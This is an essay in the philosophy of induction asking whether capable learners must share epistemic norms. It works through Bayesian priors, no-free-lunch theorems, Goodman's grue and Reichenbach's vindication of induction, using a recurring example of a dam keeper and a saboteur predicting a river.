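# Must capable learners share epistemic norms when their values differ?

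## What would it mean for all capable learners to share epistemic norms?

An epistemic norm is a standard for forming, revising or acting on beliefs, such as "proportion your confidence to the evidence" or "prefer the simpler hypothesis". Philosophers have long asked which norms a mind needs to learn anything from experience, and since the 1960s mathematicians and computer scientists have proved theorems about parts of this question. If some norms are unavoidable, every capable learner will have them whatever it wants, including people, machines and anything that may have evolved on another planet. Otherwise, two minds could both be good at finding things out but go about it in very different ways.

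*The other alignment problems*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that true beliefs help with almost any goal, so a sophisticated enough agent will come to reason well about facts without anyone having to build that in. Its example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. True beliefs about metallurgy would help it do that, while a moral concern about suffering would only get in its way. The essay may well be right that true beliefs are useful, but this doesn't show that every agent must reason in the same way.

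### Two agents and one river

Suppose a dam keeper wants to keep a valley dry and a saboteur wants to flood it. Both watch the same river gauge, which is too far upstream for either of them to affect its readings. Every morning, they each write down a 1 if the river rose overnight and a 0 if it did not. Both want to know tomorrow's digit because the keeper has to decide when to open the sluices and the saboteur has to decide when to jam them.

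*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) uses a similar set-up to study prediction in general. A predictor is a rule that takes any finite string of past digits and returns a probability for the next one. The rule covers every possible string, including those the river will never produce. A predictor is one kind of learner, which is any rule that maps the data seen so far to a prediction, a probability or a hypothesis.

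Suppose that both agents are Bayesians. A Bayesian learner starts from a prior, the probabilities it holds before any data, and revises them by conditioning. To condition on a new digit, multiply each hypothesis's probability by the probability which that hypothesis gave to the digit, then rescale so that the results add up to one. Let there be just two hypotheses. On "steady", the river rises every night. On "coin", it rises with probability one half, independently of what happened before. The keeper gives each hypothesis probability 1/2. The saboteur finds "steady" far-fetched and gives it 1/100. Then the river rises, night after night, and their probabilities for yet another rise go like this:

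| Rises so far, without a break | Keeper | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.505 |
| 3 | 0.944 | 0.537 |
| 10 | 0.9995 | 0.956 |
| 20 | 0.9999995 | 0.99995 |

We can compare the two using log loss, a standard measure of how poorly a prediction matched what happened. It is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the learner gave to the digit that came up. A learner who said one half loses one bit, and a learner who was certain and right loses nothing. Over the twenty nights, the keeper loses almost exactly 1 bit in total and the saboteur about 6.64, compared with 20 for someone who says "one half" every night.

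Regret is a learner's total loss minus that of a rival. Against a rival who believed in "steady" from the start, and so lost nothing, the keeper's regret is 1 bit and the saboteur's is 6.64, and neither figure will grow however long the river keeps rising. Sterkenburg gives the general result. If a Bayesian learner initially gives hypothesis $i$ the weight $w(i)$, its regret against a rival who simply believes $i$ is at most $-\log w(i)$ on every sequence. This holds because the learner's probability for any string is a weighted sum over its hypotheses, so it is at least $w(i)$ times the probability that hypothesis $i$ gives to the string. The regret due to a lopsided prior therefore has a fixed limit, at least against the hypotheses the prior includes.

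A prior can cause much larger errors when it gives the true hypothesis no weight. Twenty rises are also consistent with the hypothesis that the river rises for twenty nights and then never again, which neither agent gave any weight. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. Mitchell's 1980 definition, which Gordon and desJardins quote and then broaden, is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the instances. A prior is an inductive bias expressed in numbers. Learners without an explicit prior also have a bias. The usual reason for thinking they need one is the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learner beats all others across every possible situation.

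### Four things that could converge

"They will end up reasoning alike" could mean that the two agents make the same predictions, use the same method, start from the same prior, or hold themselves to the same standard of success. Agents can be alike in one of these ways and differ in another more easily than one might expect.

Learners can make nearly the same predictions without sharing epistemic norms. By the twentieth morning, the keeper and the saboteur agree to within one part in ten thousand, although they began far apart. A clerk who doesn't use Bayes' rule, and always puts 99% on whatever happened last night, nearly agrees with them too. Then one night the river fails to rise. The keeper and the saboteur drop "steady" and give a rise a 50% chance from then on, while the clerk now gives it a 1% chance. This difference wasn't visible in the earlier record, which didn't include how the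 clerk would respond to other sequences.

A shared method guarantees even less. Suppose an engineer joins the party, convinced that the river will rise on exactly twenty of the first forty nights, in random order. After ten rises in a row, only ten are left for the remaining thirty nights, so the engineer's probability for another rise is 1/3, and it falls with every further rise. The engineer applies conditioning as correctly as the keeper does. Neither is irrational on what Sterkenburg describes as the Bayesian establishment view, which goes back to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. It requires coherent degrees of belief and updating by conditioning, but doesn't constrain the prior.

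Agreement in priors would be much stronger than agreement in forecasts. Two learners with the same prior who condition on the same data will match in every prediction, on any sequence. So evidence that capable learners' forecasts will tend to agree does little to support the claim that all such learners would approach one prior.

That leaves the success criterion, the standard by which a learner counts as having succeeded. Sterkenburg separates two that are easily confused. A learner is reliable for a class of hypotheses if its probabilities approach the true ones with probability one, whichever hypothesis in the class generates the data. A learner is optimal relative to a pool of rivals if it does about as well as any of them. If nobody can predict a river, a learner may do terribly on it and still be optimal, because its rivals do terribly too. Other standards are possible. For example,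 a saboteur with a single keg of powder needs to be right about one night and may not care about total loss over the year.

### Three senses of "must"

The word "must" is similarly loose in the claim that capable learners must share something. Sometimes it means that sharing it is logically necessary. Whatever the facts about rivers, anyone who spreads probability over an endless list of hypotheses has to let the probabilities approach zero along the list, because they cannot add up to more than one. This requirement is weak because it does not settle the order of the hypotheses, so "steady" can be first on the keeper's list and nine-hundredth on the saboteur's.

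More often, "must" means "must, in order to succeed in worlds of this sort". Suppose the river is either steady or behaves like a coin toss, and success means being reliable in both cases. Then any successful learner, Bayesian or not, has to become nearly certain of another rise after a long enough run of rises, though this doesn't settle how long the run must be. A learner that only ever meets coin-like rivers doesn't have to do this, and the engineer's odd prior would do well on a river that really did have a limited supply of rises. The requirement depends on both the class of worlds and the success criterion, so someone who rejects either can avoid it.

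"Must" can also express a prediction that training or natural selection will probably produce learners of a certain kind. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) mentions an argument of this type, which it traces to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, as one possible reason to treat highly optimised agents as maximisers of expected utility. According to the argument, optimisation penalises agents that accept sure losses, and so weeds them out. Suppose the saboteur will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the river rises, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it does not. A bookmaker who sells both takes in $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever the river does. Optimisation may weed out this weakness where agents are offered such bets, but a training process in which nobody ever offers both tickets would not penalise it. How far the argument reaches therefore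 depends on details of the training process, not on logic alone.

### Hume's problem and Goodman's predicate

Why should twenty rises, or twenty thousand, count in favour of one more? David Hume raised this problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and, more briefly, in *An Enquiry concerning the Human Understanding* (1748). Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* presents Hume's argument as a dilemma. Inferring from observed cases to unobserved ones presupposes a Uniformity Principle, that the unobserved cases resemble the observed. An argument for that principle would have to be either a priori or from experience. A priori reasoning, as Hume understood it, establishes only what nobody can deny without contradiction, and we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature will change. An argument from experience would infer that nature will go on being uniform because it has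 been uniform so far, but that inference relies on the principle it is meant to support. So there is no argument for the Uniformity Principle.

The conclusion that inductive inferences are unjustified depends on a further premise, that an inference is justified only if a chain of reasoning leads from its premises to its conclusion. Many of the replies Henderson surveys challenge that premise. Some defend inductive procedures only as a means to certain epistemic ends, which is a weaker kind of justification than Hume was looking for.

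Hume meant to keep using induction. "As an agent, I am quite satisfied in the point," he wrote, but as a philosopher he wanted to know the foundation of the inference. His own explanation was custom. Having seen flame and heat together often enough, the mind expects heat when it next sees flame. But custom is a fact about minds like ours, so it leaves open whether all capable learners must reason this way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* relates an example, which Karl Popper took from Bertrand Russell, of a person whose habits of thought are not inductive. If the only defence of induction is that minds work that way, we can say that this person differs from most people, but not that the person is irrational. The same worry applies to an alien or a machine that does not reason inductively.

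Nelson Goodman added a puzzle about what "resemble" means. A thing is *grue* if someone observes it before some future time *t* and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and so also grue. If past cases support "all emeralds are green", they seem to support "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second hypothesis implies that emeralds first examined after *t* will be blue.

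The same trick works on the river. The keeper writes 1 for a rise and 0 for no rise. The saboteur writes *a* for a rise before night 1,000 and for no rise from then on, and *b* for the reverse. After 999 rises, the keeper's notebook is all 1s and the saboteur's is all *a*s. They have the same data and, in words at least, the same norm, "expect more of the same". But for night 1,000 the keeper predicts another 1, which means a rise, and the saboteur predicts another *a*, which now means no rise.

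One could object that the definition of *a* depends on a date, but the saboteur can make the same objection to the keeper's 1. To someone who starts from *a* and *b*, 1 means *a* before the thousandth night and *b* afterwards. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, argues that everything new in Goodman's riddle rests on this symmetry, and that the symmetry seldom holds. In ordinary circumstances, further facts distinguish green from grue, and an account of induction may use them. Where the symmetry is perfect, because someone has rewritten the whole of science in grue-like terms, the two descriptions may be two notations for the same facts. This seriously weakens the idea that no account of induction could ever favour green. As Norton says, it doesn't solve the older problem that any pattern can continue in many ways and a learner needs some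 basis for picking one.

### Why the answer matters

If good reasoning is forced on every capable agent, we can predict something about how minds we have never met will reason. Minsky (1985) argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* that we could converse with extraterrestrials who wanted to cooperate, because all problem-solvers face limits of space, time and materials and will find similar ways to cope. As evidence, he described an experiment in which he and a student, Daniel Bobrow, went through the first few thousand Turing machines, the simple tables of rules that mathematicians use to define computation. Most of the machines stopped, erased their input or ran in circles. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly lengthening a string of symbols by one. Minsky inferred that any mind that develops by searching through simple processes will find arithmetic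 long before it finds a rival to it.

Minsky calls these arguments "very weak" and allows that they may hold only for early stages of mental evolution, when creatures still worry about survival and control of the physical world. They also concern concepts (number, object, cause, goal) more than the handling of evidence. The keeper and the saboteur can both count to a thousand, but this doesn't help them agree about what happens at that point. Wolfram, in *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, expects less similarity between intelligences. He thinks many natural systems already perform computations as sophisticated as ours, so alien intelligence is all around us in the abstract, but its details are nothing like those of human intelligence.

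If all capable learners had to weigh evidence by the same norms, someone who knew those norms could predict much of what an artificial mind would come to believe about a power grid or a market. How it would act on those beliefs would depend on its goals, and according to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal.

Some researchers doubt that even the beliefs would converge. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, argue that much work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, relies on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence". This axiom states that rational agents with ample time, information and freedom from coercion would end up with a single correct set of beliefs, values or plans. They compare it to Euclid's parallel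 postulate, which a geometer can adopt or drop, and they drop it for facts as well as values. They hold that epistemic norms are "just as culturally contingent as any other kind of norm". *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) likewise observes that standards for evidence and authority vary significantly across cultures.

Leibo and colleagues cite evidence about people, who rely on inherited know-how without understanding why it works and often still disagree after more education and more time to think. This is good evidence about what social learning produces, but it tells us less about what a learner needs in order to predict for itself in a given class of worlds. They do distinguish disagreements that better information might resolve from those that stem from incompatible values or worldviews. The quarrel over whether the valley should flood is plainly about values.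 The quarrel over night 1,000 is harder to place, since it concerns a matter of fact that no gauge reading before that night can settle.

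## Do no-free-lunch theorems show that learners need share nothing?

More than one rule fits the river's record up to night 1,000, and the no-free-lunch theorems come from counting such rules. They show that no learner beats all others across every possible situation. People sometimes conclude that no way of reasoning is better than another and that capable minds need have nothing in common, but the theorems don't support those conclusions.

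### Counting what the data leave open

The simplest version uses only multiplication. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) consider a function $f$ that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. A learner has seen that $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$, and must predict $f(0)$.

Sixteen points remain unseen, and each could have any of 19 values, so $19^{16}$ functions fit the data, about 288 quintillion. If $f(0)$ is 7, fifteen points are still free, which leaves $19^{15}$ functions, about 15 quintillion. The count is the same for any other value of $f(0)$. In general, with $n$ inputs, $k$ possible outputs and $m$ inputs already seen, $k^{n-m}$ functions fit the data, and $k^{n-m-1}$ of them have any given value at any given unseen point.

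This applies to every learner that works from the data alone, however clever. It has the same three observations whichever of the 288 quintillion functions is true, so it gives the same answer in every case, and that answer is right for one function in nineteen.

A Bayesian who tries to avoid bias by giving all the functions equal probability still gives each value of $f(0)$ probability 1/19 after seeing the data. On the river, the equivalent is to give every possible record of a given length the same probability. Someone who does this will put one half on a rise every night, however long the river has been rising, just like someone who believed in "coin" and had never heard of "steady". This prior makes learning impossible, even though it looks the most open-minded. Testing guesses on held-back data doesn't help either if the guesses come at random from all the functions that fit the rest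 of the data. A guess that passes the test is right at the held-back points, but its values at unobserved points are still random.

Most people would say that $f(0)$ is 0, because $f_1(x)=x$ is the obvious rule. Ebtekar and colleagues set a rival beside it,

$$f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11),$$

in arithmetic that wraps around at 19 as a clock's does at 12. It fits all three observations and makes $f(0)$ equal to 9. One might object that $f_2$ comes from a large and flexible family, the cubics, which has 130,321 members here, while the straight lines number only 361. Learning theory does show that a rule chosen from a small family tends to do about as well on new cases as on old ones. But $f_2$ also belongs to a small family, the cubics that begin $x^3-4x^2$, and there are 361 of those too. A learner who starts from that family does well if $f_2$ is true and badly if $f_1$ is.

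Nothing in the three observations counts against the second family, although it seems contrived because its inventors built it to fit the data. This is the same problem as with green and grue, except that here the learner has no further facts that would favor one family over the other.

### Can experience supply the bias?

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same count also undermines the argument that we should prefer straight lines because they have served us well before. Suppose a learner faces a series of problems like the one above and sees the whole function after each one. There are $19^{19}$ functions that could come next, and we can number them. The series is then itself a function, from position to number, and the learner has seen only some of its values. So the first proof applies, and even after a hundred straight lines in a row, each possible next function comes next in equally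 many of the ways the series could continue. David Wolpert, who proved some of the first no-free-lunch theorems, has used the same point against meta-induction, a defence of induction that relies on the track records of methods.

An argument that natural selection will weed out bad reasoners needs a premise about the initial population, just as an argument about learning within a single lifetime needs one about the prior. Suppose an unlimited population contains every function on the 19 points in equal numbers, with each creature wired from birth to compute one of them. Each day brings one input, and a creature survives only if its output equals the input. The first three days bring 4, 8 and 11, so every creature still alive gets those right. If the fourth day brings a new input, one in nineteen of the remaining creatures survives, the same fraction as on the first day. Selection here is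 a form of conditioning, with the first generation as the prior and the survivors as the posterior.

Real evolution probably had a better start than the toy model. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, so functions that a small circuit can compute, such as $f_1$, turn up more often than others. If this holds wherever life begins, minds that evolved separately might share a bias towards simplicity. The cause would be physical, though, and the toy model doesn't show how strong the bias would be or how long it would last.

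Micah Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data sets and machine-learning models share a low-complexity structure, which lets one kind of model do well in many domains. Ebtekar and colleagues don't dispute this, but ask what the complexity is relative to, and why anyone should expect the pattern to continue. Past success can't answer the second question, because the result about series of problems applies to that inference too. They propose favouring whatever short programs can compute from the information a learner already has, and prove that this has low regret against any rival that doesn't contain extra information about the data.

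### The uniform average

In the 1990s, Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved no-free-lunch theorems about average performance. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, explain the idea with someone who guesses every morning whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. Guessing whether the river will rise each night illustrates it equally well. In a three-night example, R stands for a rise and N for no rise. One learner guesses R on the first night and then expects each night to repeat the one before. Another also guesses R on the first night but then expects each night to be the opposite of the one before.

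| What the river does | Mistakes by "repeat" | Mistakes by "reverse" |
|---|---|---|
| RRR | 0 | 2 |
| RRN | 1 | 1 |
| RNR | 2 | 0 |
| RNN | 1 | 1 |
| NRR | 2 | 2 |
| NRN | 3 | 1 |
| NNR | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

Each of the 128 possible learners is right every night on one record, makes one mistake on three, makes two mistakes on three, and is wrong every night on one. For any given learner, a pattern of verdicts such as right, wrong, right comes from exactly one record, because each guess and its verdict together determine what the river did that night. There are eight patterns and eight records, so every learner gets each pattern on exactly one record.

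If all eight records are equally probable, every learner will be wrong half the time on average. Wolpert and Schaffer's theorem is the same kind of result for classification, where a learner sees some labelled cases and has to label the rest. Averaged uniformly over all the ways labels could depend on cases, every learner's expected error on cases outside its training data is one half.

This equality holds if we count mistakes, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that it can fail for other measures. It does fail under log loss. Averaged over all records, a learner who always says "one half" loses one bit a night, and a learner who ever says anything else loses more. Even in a setting this hostile, one way of forecasting can be better than the rest if the success criterion punishes overconfidence.

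Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares cross-validation with anti-cross-validation. Cross-validation tests several candidate methods on data they haven't seen and keeps the one that does best, while anti-cross-validation keeps the one that does worst. Both are rules for making predictions from data, so the theorem applies to both, and anti-cross-validation wins as often as it loses when wins and losses are weighted by size. Most scientists would find this hard to accept, and Wolpert admits that it is difficult to construct problems on which anti-cross-validation wins.

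Wolpert also regards cross-validation as a formal version of the scientific method. Researchers argue about almost every other bias, such as a preference for smooth functions or for few parameters, but nobody seems to argue about this one, so it is a good candidate for a norm that all capable learners might share. However, the scientists who agree on it all live in the same world, and their agreement doesn't rule out other worlds where the opposite would work.

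Wolpert doesn't think that the uniform distribution describes reality, and uses it as a tool for comparing learners. A learner $A$ has an expected performance of

$$\sum_f (\text{performance of } A \text{ on } f) \times P(f),$$

where the sum runs over all possible problems $f$, and $P(f)$ is the probability of meeting each. The first factor depends on how the learner works and the second on what the world is like, so all that matters is how well the two are "aligned". Pointing out that the real world is far from uniform doesn't tell anyone which learner to use, because a world can depart from uniformity in a direction that suits either of two rivals.

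Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this still privileges the uniform distribution without justification. They cite a 1995 analysis in which Rao, Gordon and Spears showed that the uniform average amounts to assuming that every unseen case has a fifty-fifty chance of going either way, whatever one has seen. All learners tie under that assumption because there is nothing to learn from past cases. The assumption is also not neutral. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has pointed out that someone who extends it to infinite sequences is certain in advance that rises will make up half of all nights in the long run, and that no computer program could generate the sequence. In the 1990s Wolpert fell back on averaging over all possible priors, which also produces a tie, but weighting the priors equally needs a defence just as much. Sterkenburg and Grünwald seem right about this, since a tie on average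 gives us no reason to believe that all learners are equally good unless we have a reason to accept the average.

### For every learner, a world where it fails

A weaker claim doesn't depend on the average. For any learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other learner does well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss a precise version from a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David. If a learner sees labelled examples of no more than half the possible cases, there is a distribution on which it mislabels, in expectation, at least a quarter of all cases, while another learner mislabels none.

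The proof treats all the cases as equally probable and averages the learner's error over every way of labelling them. On average, the learner is wrong about half of the cases it hasn't seen. At least half of all the cases are unseen, so its average error is at least a quarter, and there must be some labelling on which its error is at least that high. The average is only a step in the argument, so accepting the proof doesn't require believing that all labellings are equally likely in the world. The rival that makes no mistakes on that labelling is a rule that ignores the data and always returns it. It does well only because it has the right bias.

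In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) proves stronger results about endless sequences of 0s and 1s. Suppose a learner predicts each digit outright, and succeeds on a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes. Every learner then has an "evil twin" that always predicts the opposite digit. If the learner is right from some point onwards, the twin is wrong from then on, so the two never succeed on the same sequence.

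There is also a "better but no best" theorem. For any learner and any sequence that defeats it, we can build a second learner that handles that sequence and every sequence the first one could. The second learner starts by copying the first. Each time it makes a mistake, it switches between copying the first learner and predicting the extra sequence digit by digit. On any sequence where one of these two policies is eventually right every time, the switching must stop, because the learner has no reason to leave that policy once its mistakes have ended. The second learner is therefore strictly better than the first, contrary to the old slogan that all learners are equivalent. But another sequence will always defeat the second learner, so we can build a third that is better still.

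### How rare is success?

There will always be another such sequence because any one learner succeeds on so few. If a learner starts from a finite record and its own predictions are fed back to it, it generates one complete future. It succeeds on exactly the sequences it generates this way from some finite record. Finite records are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out, so the learner's successes are countable too. The infinite sequences are uncountable, so no such numbering could include them all.

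This standard of success is arguably too strict, so Belot tries a looser one, which allows endless mistakes as long as their share of all predictions shrinks to zero. A learner that always predicts a rise now succeeds on uncountably many sequences, because the river can do anything on nights 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, provided it rises on all the rest. Counting no longer shows that failures outnumber successes, so Belot turns to topology and shows that the successes form a *meagre* set, which is small in a topological sense.

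The Banach–Mazur game illustrates what "meagre" means. Two players build an infinite sequence by taking turns to add a block of digits of any finite length. The first player wins if the finished sequence belongs to a given set, and otherwise the second player wins. The set is meagre exactly when the second player has a strategy that always wins.

Let the set contain all the sequences on which a particular learner succeeds by the looser standard. On each turn, the second player doubles the length of the sequence, choosing every new digit to contradict the learner's prediction, so at least half of the learner's predictions have been wrong by the end of the turn. This happens infinitely often, so the share of mistakes cannot shrink to zero, and the second player wins whatever the first player does.

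Belot proves similar theorems for learners that give probabilities, and for the case where both the learner and the river must follow computable rules. In the computable case, successes and failures are equally numerous, but the second player can still win by running a program. The result for learners that give probabilities depends on a choice of topology. Belot says the topology used in the proof is natural but has natural competitors.

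A meagre set of sequences can still have probability one. The sequences in which rises make up half of all nights in the long run form a meagre set, because the second player can always prevent this by adding enormous blocks of rises. Yet a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability one. More generally, for any probability distribution over sequences, there is a meagre set that has probability one. A learner whose successes form a meagre set may therefore be practically certain to succeed in the world it lives in. Belot's theorems rule out a learner that would succeed whatever the world was like. Belot writes that to adopt a way of learning is "to make a bet about what the world is like".

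### Learners that take a model as input

All of these theorems treat a learner as a fixed rule for getting from data to conclusions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call such learners "data-only" and argue that many standard methods aren't like this. Conditioning, for example, yields a conclusion from twenty rises only when combined with a prior. The keeper and the saboteur use the same method with different priors. The no-free-lunch theorems apply to each learner's method and prior taken together, but they don't show that the shared method is no better than any other.

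Sterkenburg and Grünwald's main example is empirical risk minimisation. The user supplies a class of rules as well as the data, and the method picks the rule in the class that made the fewest mistakes on the data. If the class contains $|F|$ rules, and the $n$ examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the expected error of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most

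$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln |F|}{2n}}.$$

With a thousand examples, this is about 0.059 for a thousand rules and still only 0.083 for a million. For many infinite classes, a measure of complexity such as the VC dimension can replace the number of rules. The bound holds for every distribution.

A method that picks the rule with the most mistakes obeys the reverse of this bound, so it ends up close to the worst rule in the class. Similarly, cross-validation approaches the best of its candidate methods, and anti-cross-validation approaches the worst. Relative to the class the user supplied, each standard method is plainly better than its opposite. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call it "an aberration" to hold that the two are equally justified.

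Wolpert explains how this can be true even though the two methods tie on average. Guarantees of this sort concern error over all cases, including those the learner has already seen, and they hold for each fixed truth instead of for the data actually in hand. Nobody can convert them into a statement about unseen cases, given those data, without assuming something about which truths are probable. He is right, but error over all cases and error over unseen cases often differ very little. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give the example of cases described by 40 yes-or-no features, with all combinations equally probable. With fewer than a million training examples, the two kinds of expected error differ by less than about one in a million.

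They explain that when there are many examples relative to the size of the class, the perverse method can beat the sensible one only if the best and worst rules in the class both have an error close to one half. In that case no rule in the class does much better than guessing, and the perverse method wins by a tiny margin.

Learners with very different priors could therefore all be required to favour rules that fit the data, or to do something with much the same effect. A learner must do this to make few mistakes if its class of rules contains a useful one and it has enough examples. The requirement holds only where new cases come from the same source as old ones, so it does not apply to a river that changes its behaviour on night 1,000.

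It also doesn't help anyone choose the class. If a learner chose it on the basis of earlier inferences, those inferences also relied on assumptions, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that this regress leads back to Hume's problem of induction. They add that modern neural networks fit their picture less well. The class of functions that a large network can represent is far too broad to count as a bias, and much of the bias seems to come from the training procedure, which tends to find solutions that are simple in certain respects. Two procedures that both fit the training data perfectly with the same network can generalise quite differently.

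### From "some bias" to "the same bias"

The philosopher Elliott Sober, whose argument Sterkenburg and Grünwald take up, thinks Hume confused two claims when he rested all induction on the Uniformity Principle. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that there is one assumption they all need, just as everyone having a mother doesn't mean that one woman is everyone's mother.

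The no-free-lunch theorems support only the first of these claims. Every learner needs some bias, because without one its chance of guessing $f(0)$ correctly is at most one in nineteen. But no single bias is required in all worlds, because a learner's evil twin, which has the opposite bias, succeeds on some sequences.

Two learners that succeed in the same world are less free. If each of them eventually predicts every digit of one sequence correctly, then they eventually make the same predictions. Much the same is true of probabilities. Let $\lambda$ be the true chance of a rise tonight, given the record so far, and let $p$ and $q$ be the two learners' probabilities. Then

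$$|p-q| \le |p-\lambda| + |\lambda-q|.$$

If both learners approach the truth, both terms on the right shrink to zero, so the gap between $p$ and $q$ does too. Belot uses this inequality in the other direction to build an evil twin for a learner that gives probabilities. The twin assigns probability 9/10 to whichever digit the learner rates less likely, so the two always differ by at least 2/5. Whatever the true chance, one of them must be wrong by at least 1/5, so there is no data source that both could learn.

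Learners that succeed in the same world must therefore make effectively the same predictions about whatever is tested in that world, but they need not share methods or priors. How much they must agree depends on both the world and the success criterion. By Belot's looser standard, for example, two successful learners could forever contradict each other on nights 10, 100, 1,000 and so on.

The creatures from the evolutionary example show how little this can be. After three days the survivors all agree about 4, 8 and 11, but if the first generation contained every function, all $19^{16}$ ways of treating the other inputs are still present among them. If every input eventually came up, the survivors would all compute the same function, although one might copy the input and another look up the answer in a table. If 0 never came up, they would never have to agree about $f(0)$.

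## Can induction be justified as the method that works if any method does?

No learner succeeds in every world, but one might succeed in every world where success is possible. In the 1930s the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach tried to defend induction in this way. In *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, he accepts Hume's point that nobody can show that inductive conclusions are true, but denies that we need to. A physician who can't promise that surgery will save a patient may still know that "if there is any remedy, it is an operation", and that is reason enough to operate. Philosophers call such an argument a vindication. It aims to show only that a method succeeds if any method does. If exactly one method had a vindication, every learner would have a reason to use it, whatever they wanted.

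### Reichenbach's argument

Reichenbach takes the aim of induction to be finding the limits of relative frequencies. Let $f_n$ be the share of the first $n$ nights on which the river rose. This share has the limit $p$ if, for any margin, however small, $f_n$ eventually comes within that margin of $p$ and stays there. Predicting with certainty is the special case where the limit is 1.

His method, now called the straight rule, is to suppose that the limit equals the frequency observed so far. After 12 rises in 20 nights, the keeper posits a limit of 0.6 and revises the figure every morning.

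If the limit exists, then by definition $f_n$ eventually comes as close to it as you like and stays that close. The straight rule's posit is $f_n$, so the rule finds the limit. If there is no limit, no method can find it. The straight rule therefore finds the limit if any method does.

The argument doesn't assume that nature is uniform, so it avoids the circularity Hume described. But it doesn't show that there is a limit, or how long the rule will take to get near it. Shaffer (2019), in *Reichenbach, Russell and the Metaphysics of Induction*, quotes Laurence BonJour's complaint that such a justification gives no reason to think inductive conclusions are likely to be true. Reichenbach would have agreed, since he called an inductive conclusion a wager. A more damaging complaint is that many other methods pass the same test.

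### Rival rules with the same limit

If the saboteur adds $1/n$ to the observed frequency, the correction shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so this rule finds every limit that the straight rule finds. So does Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary rise and one imaginary night without a rise to the record. A Bayesian who starts out treating all limiting frequencies as equally probable predicts this way.

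| Nights | Rises | Straight rule | Straight rule plus $1/n$ | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.600 | 0.800 | 0.571 |
| 20 | 12 | 0.600 | 0.650 | 0.591 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.600 | 0.610 | 0.598 |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 0.6000 | 0.6001 | 0.6000 |

These differences are small, but the argument doesn't limit their size. A rule that posits 0.05 for the first million nights, regardless of the evidence, and then switches to the straight rule also finds every limit. For any finite record and any number between 0 and 1, some rule that finds every limit posits that number on that record. The keeper and the saboteur could therefore both use vindicated rules and disagree every night of their lives.

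Reichenbach knew about the corrections. He thought the choice among these rules mattered little, because they all converge on the same value, and that the straight rule carried the smallest risk. Briesen, in *In Defence of Science*, adds that the rivals are more complicated and work only because they approach the straight rule. I don't think either defence is enough. The saboteur could reply that the straight rule approaches Laplace's rule just as surely as Laplace's approaches it. The straight rule also isn't always less risky. After a single night it posits 0 or 1, where Laplace's rule posits 1/3 or 2/3, and if the river behaves like a fair coin, Laplace's rule is closer.

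### Salmon's repair

Wesley Salmon, who had studied under Reichenbach, proposed two further conditions in *On Vindicating Induction* (1963) to try to eliminate the rivals. The normalising conditions require posits to behave like frequencies, so the posits for outcomes that exclude each other and cover every case must add up to one. The saboteur's rule fails this requirement because, after 12 rises in 20 nights, it posits 0.65 for rises and 0.45 for nights without a rise, which add up to 1.10.

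Laplace's rule passes, but it has trouble with the other condition, linguistic invariance, which requires that posits not depend on an arbitrary choice of words. Suppose the keeper divides the nights without a rise into "fall" and "level". With three outcomes, Laplace's rule adds three imaginary nights instead of two, so the posit for a rise drops from 13/22 to 13/23 even though the river's behavior hasn't changed. The straight rule gives 12/20 in either vocabulary.

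If a rule's posit for an outcome depends only on how often the outcome has occurred and on the number of nights, the conditions together leave only the straight rule. We can describe the 20 nights so finely that each belongs to its own category. The categories have equal frequencies, so they get equal posits, and since the posits must add up to one, each is 1/20. "Rise" covers twelve of the categories, and its posit mustn't depend on whether we use one word or twelve, so it has to be 12/20, the observed frequency.

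The weak point is the assumption that only the counts matter. A keeper with opinions about rivers might add to the counts one imaginary night of rising, half a night of falling and half a night of staying level. The posit for a rise is then 13/22, however the other nights divide between falling and staying level. This rule satisfies both conditions and converges to the limiting frequency whenever there is one, but its imaginary nights amount to a prior. So Salmon's conditions exclude the rival rules that encode no prior opinion about the river, but not those that do.

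The straight rule can also contradict itself on grue-like predicates, since it would project both the keeper's 1s and the saboteur's *a*s past night 1,000. Salmon therefore restricted the predicates the rule may use. The restriction is sensible, but it is an inductive bias that the argument from limits does not justify.

### The short run, and rivers without a limit

Suppose the river doesn't rise for a million nights and then rises every night forever. The limiting frequency of rises is 1, but the straight rule posits 0 for the first million nights. Briesen grants that we can never tell whether we have reached the limit, but doesn't think this is fatal, because the rule will still get there. That may be good enough for an inquiry with no deadline, but the keeper has to decide about the sluices tonight, and a rule can converge later whatever the keeper posits tonight.

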